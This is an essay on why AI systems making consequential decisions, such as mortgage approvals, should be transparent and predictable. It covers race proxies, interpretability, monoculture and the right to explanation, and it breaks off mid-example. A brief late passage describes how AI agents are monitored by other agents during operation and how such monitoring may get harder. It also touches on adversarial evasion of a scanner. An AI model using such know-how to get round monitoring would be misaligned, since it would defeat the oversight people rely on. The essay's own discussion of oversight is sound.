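# Transparency and predictability as requirements for AI systems that make socially consequential decisions

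## What did Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask of AI systems that make social decisions?

People commonly require AI systems that make consequential decisions about others, such as who gets a loan, to be transparent and predictable. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out how and why a system reached its decisions. Predictability is the degree to which decision subjects, the people a system makes or recommends decisions about, can tell in advance how it will decide their case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) gave an early argument for both in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. Nick Bostrom was then a philosopher at Oxford University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A draft was circulating by 2011, and Cambridge University Press published it three years later as a handbook chapter,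 so the argument is older than most of the systems people now apply it to.

### The mortgage case

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin by imagining a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm isn't told applicants' race, which was one of the bank's reasons for adopting it. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When someone submits applications from ten real people whom a separate panel of human judges considers about equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

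The case is hypothetical, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought something like it might already be happening. Lending has since moved much closer to it. In *AI in mortgages*, Alba (2026) cites a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders reported using AI or machine learning in 2024, up from 15% in 2023. In WTOP News' *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026), the lender Better puts its median decision time at two minutes and 24 seconds. An executive at Univest, a more cautious bank, says in the same article that AI there summarises tax returns and a human makes the decision.

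A system with no information about race can still sort people by race. The algorithm in the story is a learned system, meaning that its decision rule came from training on data rather than from a programmer. Typically the bank supplies records of old loans, including which borrowers repaid, and a training procedure adjusts the rule until its outputs match those records as closely as possible. If borrowers from certain districts defaulted more often, the rule will tend to count those districts against later applicants. If mostly black families live there, the address becomes a proxy for race, which means it is permitted information that stands in for forbidden information.

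In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's version, an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses of applicants who were born in, or once lived in, very poor areas. The word "once" does a lot of work here, because it explains how the ten applicants could look alike to the human panel. A person can leave a poor district, earn a good salary and clear every debt, and the old address stays on the record. (Why the approval rate should keep falling, and not merely sit low, they leave open. A fixed rule would need a changing pool of applicants to produce such a trend. A bank that keeps retraining its system on its own recent loans might produce one with no change in who applies.)

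Some arithmetic shows how much an address can give away. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, works like this for a proxy:

odds of group membership, given the address = (share of group members with such an address ÷ share of everyone else with one) × odds before anyone looked at the address

An application form that never mentions race can still contain most of the information about it. In a pool where one applicant in ten is black, the starting odds that an applicant is black are 1 to 9. If a certain set of addresses is ten times as common among black applicants as among the others, the odds for someone who lives there rise to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. If that person also has a surname that is five times as common among black applicants, and surname and address are unrelated within each group, the odds rise to 50 to 9, or about 85%.

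Sharma (2026) points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that this is why blindness to the protected attribute is not enough in machine learning, because ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, adopts a definition of "proxy capacity" as the extent to which the protected attribute can be recreated from another feature. He adds that averages can hide this capacity. His example is a variable that equals 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. The variable may reveal little across the whole population, but anyone with a 1 certainly belongs to the group, and a flexible model can single out that value. Lenders usually respond by deleting the feature, which makes their predictions worse, since an address may also help predict repayment.

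Researchers have since run tests like the one with the ten applicants. In a 2024 study summarised by WTOP News, a team at Lehigh University gave large language models pairs of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's race. The models consistently recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for the black applicants, and the gap seemed to disappear when the researchers told the models to disregard race. That instruction deals with race as a stated fact. In the experiments of *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), the researchers removed the mention of race but left a hint, the university that the applicant had attended. The hint activated the same internal layers of the model as an explicit statement of race. These were general-purpose language models, and the proprietary ones that lenders such as Rocket and Better run may behave differently, but the mechanism that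 Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined is real.

### Trees and networks

Anyone who can submit applications can run the test with the ten applicants, without access to the algorithm's internals. The result is weak evidence by itself, because ten is a small number and the panel may have missed a legitimate difference. More importantly, the test doesn't show the bank what to repair. To learn that, somebody has to find out which information drives the decisions, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that how hard this is depends on the kind of system the bank has bought.

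A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether an applicant owes more than 40% of their income and, if so, whether they have missed a payment in the past two years. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. In a learned tree, the training procedure selects the questions and cut-off points, but the result is still a chart that a person can read. An auditor can see why the system refused an applicant by following that applicant's path through the tree, and would see any question on it about a former address.

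A neural network turns the application into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable values called weights, adds the results, applies a simple transformation and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the final number fits the historical records. Large networks have billions of weights. The influence of an address may be spread thinly across many of them and mixed with the influence of everything else, and no single weight corresponds to a reason that a loan officer could write in a letter.

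Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if a system is based on a complicated neural network or genetic algorithm, it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, it judges applicants by race. A genetic algorithm generates many variants of a program, keeps the ones that perform best and varies those again. By contrast, Bostrom and Yudkowsky call decision trees and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one factor bears on the probability of another, "much more transparent to programmer inspection", citing a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman.

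Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter compares decision trees with neural networks in only two sentences, which concern how easily a programmer can inspect each design. A common summary wrongly says that they argue for decision trees and against neural networks because trees satisfy social norms such as transparency and respect for precedent. Precedent comes up several paragraphs after the comparison, in a passage that mentions no particular kind of algorithm. They do want developers to build systems that are transparent as well as powerful, and a reader could take that as a reason to prefer trees where trees work well enough. But they never propose that banks, or anyone else, replace neural networks with decision trees, and they do not rule out making a neural network easier to inspect.

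*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, which the supervisors stress is a small sample. The banks mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring, and kept neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. Even so, a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models arrive at results. Models based on decision trees can also be hard to interpret. Gradient boosting, a popular technique, adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. An auditor can read any one tree and still struggle to explain why the total led to a particular applicant's rejection. The chapter's contrast between decision trees and neural networks holds best for a single tree of modest size.

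### What the system takes over with the job

After discussing the mortgage case, Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim more generally that much of machine ethics is ordinary engineering. In their view, designing a robot arm that doesn't crush people who wander into its reach is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa. The arm may require new programming, but it raises no new moral question, because everyone already agrees that machines shouldn't crush people.

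Bostrom and Yudkowsky think an AI system "inherits the social requirements" when it takes on "cognitive work with social dimensions", meaning mental tasks that humans used to perform and that carry social expectations. The loan officer whom the algorithm replaces had to predict who would repay, but a refused applicant could also expect that someone was able to give the reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask the reader to imagine that no bank in the world will approve a seemingly excellent application, and that nobody knows why or can find out even in principle. Perhaps the algorithm associates the applicant's first name with people who don't pay their debts.

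It matters that no bank in the world will lend to the applicant in the story. A person turned down by one eccentric loan officer can try another bank, but if every bank relies on the same system, or on systems trained on similar records, every bank will refuse them. Most readers will share the reaction this vivid example invites. Bostrom and Yudkowsky rely on it almost entirely, though, since they state that the requirements pass from the human to the machine and offer no separate argument that they must.

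Bostrom and Yudkowsky list six requirements: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability, and not making innocent victims "scream with helpless frustration". They write that all six apply to humans who perform social functions, so anyone who designs an algorithm to replace human judgment in those functions must consider them too. They call the list a small sample and add that the six might never come up in a machine learning journal whose contributors care about how well an algorithm scales to more computers.

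Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain some of these requirements more fully than others. They devote a paragraph to responsibility, meaning who takes the blame when a system fails. They argue that bureaucrats already hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so widely that no one person carries it, and that a machine with a reputation for disinterested judgment would shield them even better. Giving an official the power to override the system may not help, because an official who lets a bad decision stand can blame the machine, but one who overrides it wrongly takes the blame personally. They don't explain incorruptibility by name, and the closest requirement they discuss is robustness against manipulation. Their example is a scanner that searches airline luggage for weapons, whose designers have to assume that somebody is looking for a shape that, when placed beside a pistol, stops the scanner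 from recognising the pistol. They discuss auditability only through the auditor in the mortgage case.

### Transparent to whom, predictable to whom

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the most attention to transparency and predictability, which they describe with different people in mind. In their explanation of transparency, programmers and an auditor inspect the system. These are overseers, people or bodies whose job is to check a system's decisions. The applicant benefits indirectly, because someone can find out what went wrong. They describe predictability as something AI systems owe to "those they govern", the decision subjects. Their model is *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions in similar cases, which lets people make plans and sign contracts knowing how a court will treat them. They admit that an engineer may find it incomprehensible to tie the future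 to the past while technology keeps improving.

A system can be transparent or predictable without being both. A bank could give a regulator its complete decision tree and tell applicants nothing. The regulator would understand every refusal, but applicants still couldn't predict whether they would be approved. Or a bank could use a neural network that nobody can read, and publicly guarantee approval to anyone whose deposit exceeds a stated sum and whose debts stay below a stated share of income. Applicants who met the terms could count on a loan even though no auditor could explain the network. An auditor's explanation comes after the decision, but someone deciding whether to pay off a credit card before applying needs the information months earlier.

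A system is repeatable if it gives the same output for the same input, but that alone does not make it predictable to the people it judges. A neural network with fixed weights will normally return the same score for the same application, but this does not help an applicant who cannot see the weights predict the score. Repeatability is mostly useful to overseers, who can resubmit a refused application with one detail changed, such as the address, and see whether the decision changes. Singh and colleagues found that none of the 13 banks lets its models keep learning after deployment, in order to keep them stable and auditable. However, Chang (2026), in *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, warns that AI systems for mortgage decisions can be non-deterministic, which means that the same file may produce different answers on different runs.

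The American mortgage market clearly illustrates the difference. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders, runs an automated system called Desktop Underwriter, which helps lenders determine whether a loan meets the company's requirements. Fannie Mae says in *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026) that the system applies the same criteria to every application. Until November 2025, one requirement was a minimum credit score from an outside company, and borrowers could compare that number with their own scores. Fannie Mae announced the end of that minimum in *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* and replaced it with a threshold on its proprietary risk assessment. The company told lenders in a passage dated 17 June 2026 in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2026) that it would change its minimum credit risk standard for new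 files created from 27 June onwards, and that it expected moderately fewer approvals. The notes do not state either the old or the new standard.

Two households with identical finances, one with a file created on 26 June and the other a day later, could therefore get different answers, and neither could have worked out its answer beforehand. Each would have been treated the same as everyone else who applied that day. Fannie Mae does publish some of the factors it considers, including the ratio of debt to income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A borrower can tell from these that paying down debt should help, but not how much they would need to pay down.

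## Why should a machine inherit the requirements of the job it takes over?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave readers to work out for themselves why social requirements should pass from a person to a machine. The argument seems to need four steps:

1. People whose job is to make consequential decisions about others must meet certain requirements, such as being able to give reasons and deciding in ways that those affected can foresee.
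2. These requirements attach to the role, and to the power that comes with it, and not to the human being who fills it.
3. When an institution hands the decisions to an AI system, the role and its power over people remain.
4. So the requirements still apply when the system decides.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, because many workplace requirements attach to the human being rather than the job. The law limits how long a lorry driver can drive without a break because people get tired, so there would be no reason to apply the limit to a driverless lorry. The duty to stop for pedestrians would still apply, because they get hurt whoever or whatever is driving. A sceptic could say that asking loan officers for reasons is like requiring lorry drivers to rest. Loan officers can be prejudiced or careless, and a supervisor who reads their reasons has some chance of noticing. If that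 were the only purpose of asking for reasons, a bank with a provably unprejudiced algorithm could stop asking. The chapter describes its list as "criteria that apply to humans performing social functions", which fits both the sceptic's view and the view that the requirements belong to the job.

Step 3 mentions the institution because an algorithm can't owe anyone a reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write as if the algorithm itself inherits the requirements, but if a mortgage system doesn't explain its decisions to applicants, the people who built it or chose to use it are at fault.

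### Due process without an official

Before the chapter appeared, the American legal scholar Danielle Citron had given one reason to accept step 2. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) starts from two procedures that American law imposes on government agencies. An agency that wants a new rule has to publish the proposal and invite comments. When it applies a rule to a particular person, for instance by stopping their benefits, it has to notify them and hear their side. Hearings let people argue about their own cases, while public rulemaking settles policy questions that would otherwise come up at every hearing. Both procedures work only if the agency states its reasons clearly.

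Citron worries that an automated system makes rules and decides cases at the same time. Programmers inevitably alter a policy when they turn it into code, and the altered version then determines who gets paid. The public had no chance to comment on that version because no agency proposed it, and claimants can't challenge it at a hearing if nobody there knows it exists. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later law article, reports that programmers wrote mistaken rules into American public benefits systems, usually by accident, and that the systems cut off people's payments without explanation. Claimants struggled to challenge these decisions because the systems lacked audit trails, the records needed to reconstruct how a decision was made.

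On this account, claimants need notice and a hearing because of what the agency can do to them. Replacing the official with software doesn't change that, so step 2 seems to hold for government agencies. It is weaker for banks, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds the American government, not private lenders. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that the due process tradition should also shape safeguards for scoring systems. Regulators could test the systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals could challenge decisions based on scores that miscategorise them. These safeguards may be good policy, but it takes a moral argument to show that a private lender owes its applicants what an agency owes its claimants.

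### What applicants need to know

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes such an argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. goes through an entire criminal process without learning the charge or the rules. She then turns to Washington, D.C., which began scoring its teachers in 2009 with a model called IMPACT. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs because of their scores could find nobody to explain how the scores were reached.

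Vredenburgh says that these people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent your interests to decision-makers and pursue those interests under an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, adjusting your behaviour to them in advance, and holding someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. People can adjust in advance only if decisions are predictable, and they can hold someone to account only if they can find out what happened. Vredenburgh's argument therefore gives a common basis for predictability and transparency, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain separately.

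Vredenburgh limits the argument to institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people make rules and apply them to others, and may do so unfairly or without knowing what the others need. Non-voluntary institutions include courts, which nobody can opt out of, and private bodies that distribute goods too important to do without, such as banks where people need credit to carry out their plans. She says explicitly that none of this depends on algorithms, and Kafka's court worked without them. If she is right, step 2 follows, because the applicant's position creates the need for an explanation, whoever or whatever makes the decision.

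A right also must not overburden the people who have to respect it. Vredenburgh therefore asks decision-makers only for a high-level description of their rules and the reasons for them, along with general information about what causes the outcomes the rules reward, such as loan repayment. She also proposes free expert help, like the help caseworkers give welfare claimants.

Her example is an Australian system, widely known as Robodebt, that sent people notices claiming they had been overpaid benefits. The system calculated fortnightly income by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money. Once campaigners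 had publicised the method, people could contest their notices without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

Robodebt suits Vredenburgh's proposal well because its rule was one line of arithmetic. The usual way to get a high-level rule from a neural network is to build a simpler model whose outputs mostly match the network's. If the two outputs differ in an applicant's case, the explanation the applicant receives would be unfaithful, meaning that it wouldn't report what produced the decision. Vredenburgh accepts some inaccuracy when an institution hands out benefits, but when it distributes harms, or things people are entitled to, she thinks the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to satisfy them.

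### What the powerful owe to everyone else

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, begins with the decision-maker's power instead of the applicant's needs. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He thinks anyone who holds it must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and what gives them the right to use it. Good results can justify only what the power is used for, so even a wise and kind dictator has no right to rule.

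Lazar adds a publicity requirement for power that governs people when the stakes are high. Any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine whether those in power are following proper procedures and have the authority they claim. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town did select the constable, but nobody can show it, so Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority.

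He concludes that decision-makers owe explanations primarily to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected, which many defenders of explanation would find surprising. If an agency treats someone correctly but doesn't explain its decision, that person may have no complaint, but everyone else does, because the agency exercised power in their name and they can't check how. Officials have to show which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised it. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, and they don't have to explain every case as it happens, as long as they could if asked.

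Lazar's argument supports step 2 even more directly than Vredenburgh's, since in his view the duty comes from holding power and stays with the institution when it automates. But it is unclear whether a bank governs anyone. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions, and his clearest examples are state agencies and the large internet platforms. A small lender with many competitors hardly fits this definition, though a company that supplies the same system to every lender comes closer. Lazar mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Before such software, nobody could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of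 fairness.

### When every bank refuses

Vredenburgh tells the story of Kyle Behm, whose case partly resembles that of the applicant whom "no bank in the world" will accept. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would have kept applying.

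The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have examined what might be wrong with this kind of exclusion. They begin by conceding that an employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces, doesn't wrong them by that alone. If the reason conceals racial discrimination, or the employer promised to use other criteria, the wrong lies in the discrimination or the broken promise. Otherwise the applicant is complaining only that the employer should pursue its own interests more efficiently, and it would be odd for the employer to owe that to a stranger.

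Creel and Hellman think the case is different when a whole sector uses the same criterion, because someone who fails it once will fail it everywhere. Shutting a person out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm that needs a justification, and there is none for an arbitrary criterion. Even if a criterion makes money for lenders, that may not justify so much harm. A system could pass the standard statistical tests for fairness between groups and still keep out the same individuals every time, so those tests can't show whether the exclusion is justified. Breaking up a monopoly might not help either, because competing companies that train on the same data tend to learn the same accidental patterns.

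Creel and Hellman's view supports placing requirements on automated systems, but not the argument that those requirements are inherited. If a lone loan officer can turn people down for silly reasons without wronging them, a system that replaces the officer inherits no duty to have better reasons. On Creel and Hellman's view, the duty arises because the system operates in so many places, and the institutions that share it may owe applicants more than any of the human loan officers did.

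Shared systems can also lead the institutions that use them to make worse decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two competing firms, each of which can screen applicants with its own method or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. In this model, each firm can gain by adopting the algorithm even though the two firms together then make worse decisions on average.

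An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own method ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third, and the other two are in random order. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

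| | Rival uses its own method | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its own method | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They then hire the top two names on a single list, and one of them gets the good candidate 85% of the time. If both had kept their own methods, one of them would have got the good candidate 88% of the time, because the firm choosing second would have had an independent chance to spot the candidate if the first had missed them.

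The loss in this example is small, and recent theoretical work suggests that it often will be. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that shared algorithms can do only modest harm to overall welfare if firms choose rationally whether to adopt them. If the shared algorithm averages independent estimates of each candidate, firms become almost certain to hire only the best people as the number of estimates grows. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms do much better when they take their competitors into account than when they all chase the same top-scoring applicants. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. However, these results concern totals, which barely change when every firm wrongly rejects one person, and Creel and Hellman object to what happens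 to that person.

How much this matters depends on whether different AI models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On average, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 12.7% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

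Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues had no human comparison group for these questions, but they cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

In a separate test closer to Behm's situation, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs themselves. They then measured how much each model's ratings differed from the human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

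The researchers used the ratings to simulate a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, since all the firms would interview the same people. Choosing different models therefore gave applicants far less than 20 independent chances. The 20% is not a measure of injustice, though, because some of the applicants every firm passed over may have been plainly unsuited to the job.

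Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which firms also had to fill their vacancies, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better on average, because a favoured applicant received many offers and could choose among them. But applying to more firms helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, and only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

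The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but if the link between accuracy and agreement has held, they share more of the mistakes they still make. Vredenburgh suggests that personalised explanations matter less where banks have to use several different credit-scoring models, since a person rejected by one model can try another. But having several models is less of a substitute for an explanation if they make the same mistakes.

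### Are people any easier to read?

Human decision-makers are opaque too. People often explain their decisions with reasons they made up afterwards but sincerely believe, and human judges are measurably inconsistent. John Zerilli and colleagues therefore asked in 2019 whether demands for transparency hold algorithms to a double standard. If nobody really knows why a loan officer rejected an application, a machine that takes over the job seems to have little transparency to inherit.

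Lazar replies that institutions can explain their decisions without knowing anyone's private motives. A loan officer can say which policy she followed, what evidence she had and who authorised her to decide, and all of that can be true and checkable even if her motives are unclear. Lenders also usually require written criteria, forms and second signatures rather than relying on one person's hunch, partly because they know that people are unreliable. If a learned system replaces both the officer and the written criteria she applied, the bank loses an explanation it used to have, so it is not a double standard to keep requiring one.

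Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One plausible reason to agree is scale, since a fault in a widely used system can affect the same applicant at several banks.

The objection succeeds against the demand for a complete account of what happened inside a neural network, since no institution has ever supplied one for its employees' brains. It also succeeds for decisions that society has always left to private judgement. For example, nobody audits a magazine editor's choice of poems, so software that chose them would inherit very few requirements.

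### Decisions that nobody has to explain

Other critics deny that people have a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, though they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz criticise Vredenburgh's argument in particular. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and somebody else can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these qualities sometimes conflict with the accuracy of the decision, because nobody can fully state the criteria in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them along the way. Choosing someone to lead a new research group might be an example. A committee that had to reduce its judgement to checkable reasons would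 tend to favour whatever is easy to write down, such as the number of publications, and might choose a worse leader. They find the same trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation, and that where people deserve a full explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

This seems right about research leaders, and it does little damage to the inheritance argument, which doesn't depend on a general right. A system takes over whatever duties the role already had. If a human committee owed candidates no detailed reasons, a committee that uses software owes them none either. Lending is a harder case. Many banks state their criteria in advance, but a learned system is useful because it discovers criteria that nobody had thought of. Even so, the mortgage applicant in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story suspects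 racial discrimination, which Cordasco and Véliz's own appeal to fairness and legality would cover.

The philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that the explanations people want from automated systems may be difficult or impossible to extract, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

### When a good record might be enough

The bioethicist Alex John London has made the best-known case for putting outcomes first, using examples from medicine. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because it worked. Buijsman (2026) summarises London's reasoning in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Medicine often has good evidence that a treatment works but a poor theory of why. If hospitals preferred an explainable diagnostic system to a more accurate one, some patients would go undiagnosed and others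 would have tests they didn't need.

Lazar answers that medicine has features which many other uses of AI lack. Researchers can test a diagnostic system in randomised trials. Patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest will never find out whether the prediction was right, since the defendant had no chance to prove it wrong. Similarly, a bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans but learns nothing comparable about the people it refused, so its record is weakest on the decisions applicants complain about. The bank and the applicant also want different things, unlike a doctor and a patient.

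Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, challenges London's position on its own terms by pointing out that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions if a person has the final say. In one experiment he cites, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Those who worked alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could consult an AI system that was right 86% of the time scored 53.9%, because they usually stuck with their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those helped by a more accurate system chose worse than those helped by a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

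Explanations would not necessarily fix this. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, showing people the factors behind an output hardly improves their decisions and doesn't help them predict what the system will do next. He attributes this to the poor quality of current explanations, and cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the specific task did reduce blind reliance. He also concedes that if an opaque system produces better final results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

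London's argument is therefore strong for a system that reads scans or recommends a drug dose, provided that trials have tested it together with the doctors who will use it. For loans, even perfectly measured accuracy would not be enough. Suppose that people with the first name in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example do default slightly more often, and that the most accurate system available uses this fact. The bank could then refuse an applicant with that name who has a steady job and no debts, and who has no idea what to change or whom to ask. The system's accuracy is a good reason for the bank to use it, but the applicant still has no way to find out why the bank refused or to argue that the name shouldn't count.

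## What can be inspected while a system runs, or from the record of a run?

Whether anyone could answer that applicant depends on what the bank can find out about its own system. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by Kathleen Creel, whose argument about shared lending systems appeared above, analyses what people can find out about such software, mostly using examples from science. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second, and some of them want to understand the algorithms that discard the rest. Creel studies the opacity that remains when a skilled person has full access, so she sets aside companies that hide their code and users who lack the training to read it.

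### Rule, code and run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule the system applies. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran in a particular case, including its input data and hardware.

A person can easily have one of these without the others. Programmers can write the same rule in many ways, so someone who knows that a bank refuses people whose debts exceed 40% of their income still knows nothing about the code that checks it. The code may also be wrong. Creel describes cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey who knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate. When they ran the same model through both, they uncovered coding errors that their field hadn't noticed.

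Knowing the rule and the code doesn't reveal what happened in a particular run either. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data even if the program is flawless. In social decisions, bad input is a more likely problem. Creel gives the example of the risk scores that American courts use in bail and sentencing, which often rely on a defendant's number of past arrests. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, the scores will be skewed, and nobody could tell from the formula without knowing how the arrest data were produced.

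An engineer who has a neural network's weights and one application can calculate the response of every unit, layer by layer, and arrive at the network's score. This is feasible for a small network. Even after tracing the entire run, though, the engineer can't say what rule the network follows or how much each unit contributed. Creel notes that a learned system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. Engineers can understand the training algorithm and still not know how the resulting one reaches its decisions.

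Creel also rejects the idea that a system is transparent if a person can step through its calculation for one case, because even very complicated systems have some simple cases. An application with a blank income field might trigger an immediate error message, and an auditor who followed that path would learn nothing about how the system handles other applications.

Greif adds in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people differ in what they want to learn about a system. A trace of every unit's response may be what an engineer needs to find a bug but would be useless to the applicant.

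### When a record is enough

The philosopher Paul Humphreys described computations as opaque when they run too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that the obstacle is a computation's size, not its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a person can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs, the records that a program leaves as it runs. Checking a printout of every step of a long computation might take more than a lifetime, however fast or slow the computer was.

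Creel seems to be right about most loan decisions. A refused applicant complains days or weeks later, and by then a good record matters most. The bank needs to have saved the application exactly as the system received it, the version of the model that scored it, the score, and the cut-off that applied that day. Some laws require logs, as a later section discusses. If the bank has retrained the model and kept no copy of the old one, rerunning the application may give a different answer and prove nothing about the original refusal.

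A record is less useful when harm is fast or irreversible. A bank can reconsider a mortgage it refused, although another buyer may have taken the house by then. The bank may never recover money that its system has sent to a fraudster. If a system makes one payment every ten seconds and staff read the logs once a day, it can make 8,640 payments before anyone notices a fault.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, divides oversight into audits before a system goes into use, monitoring while it operates, and investigation after an incident. The main reason for live monitoring, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), is that a warning can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review in time to prevent harm. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as web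 browsers. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an agent is typically monitored by another AI agent, which reviews the first agent's actions and the text it writes while planning them.

### One application and a decision tree

Take an invented applicant who wants to buy a house for $240,000. She has a deposit of $36,000, or 15% of the price. She earns $4,000 a month and pays $300 a month on existing debts, and the mortgage would cost another $1,400 a month. She has never missed a payment. Years ago she lived in a very poor district, like the applicants in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story. The bank uses a decision tree with three questions:

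1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past two years? If so, refuse. If not, go to question 2.
2. Would debt payments, including the new mortgage, exceed 40% of income? If not, approve. If so, go to question 3.
3. Is the deposit at least 20% of the price? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

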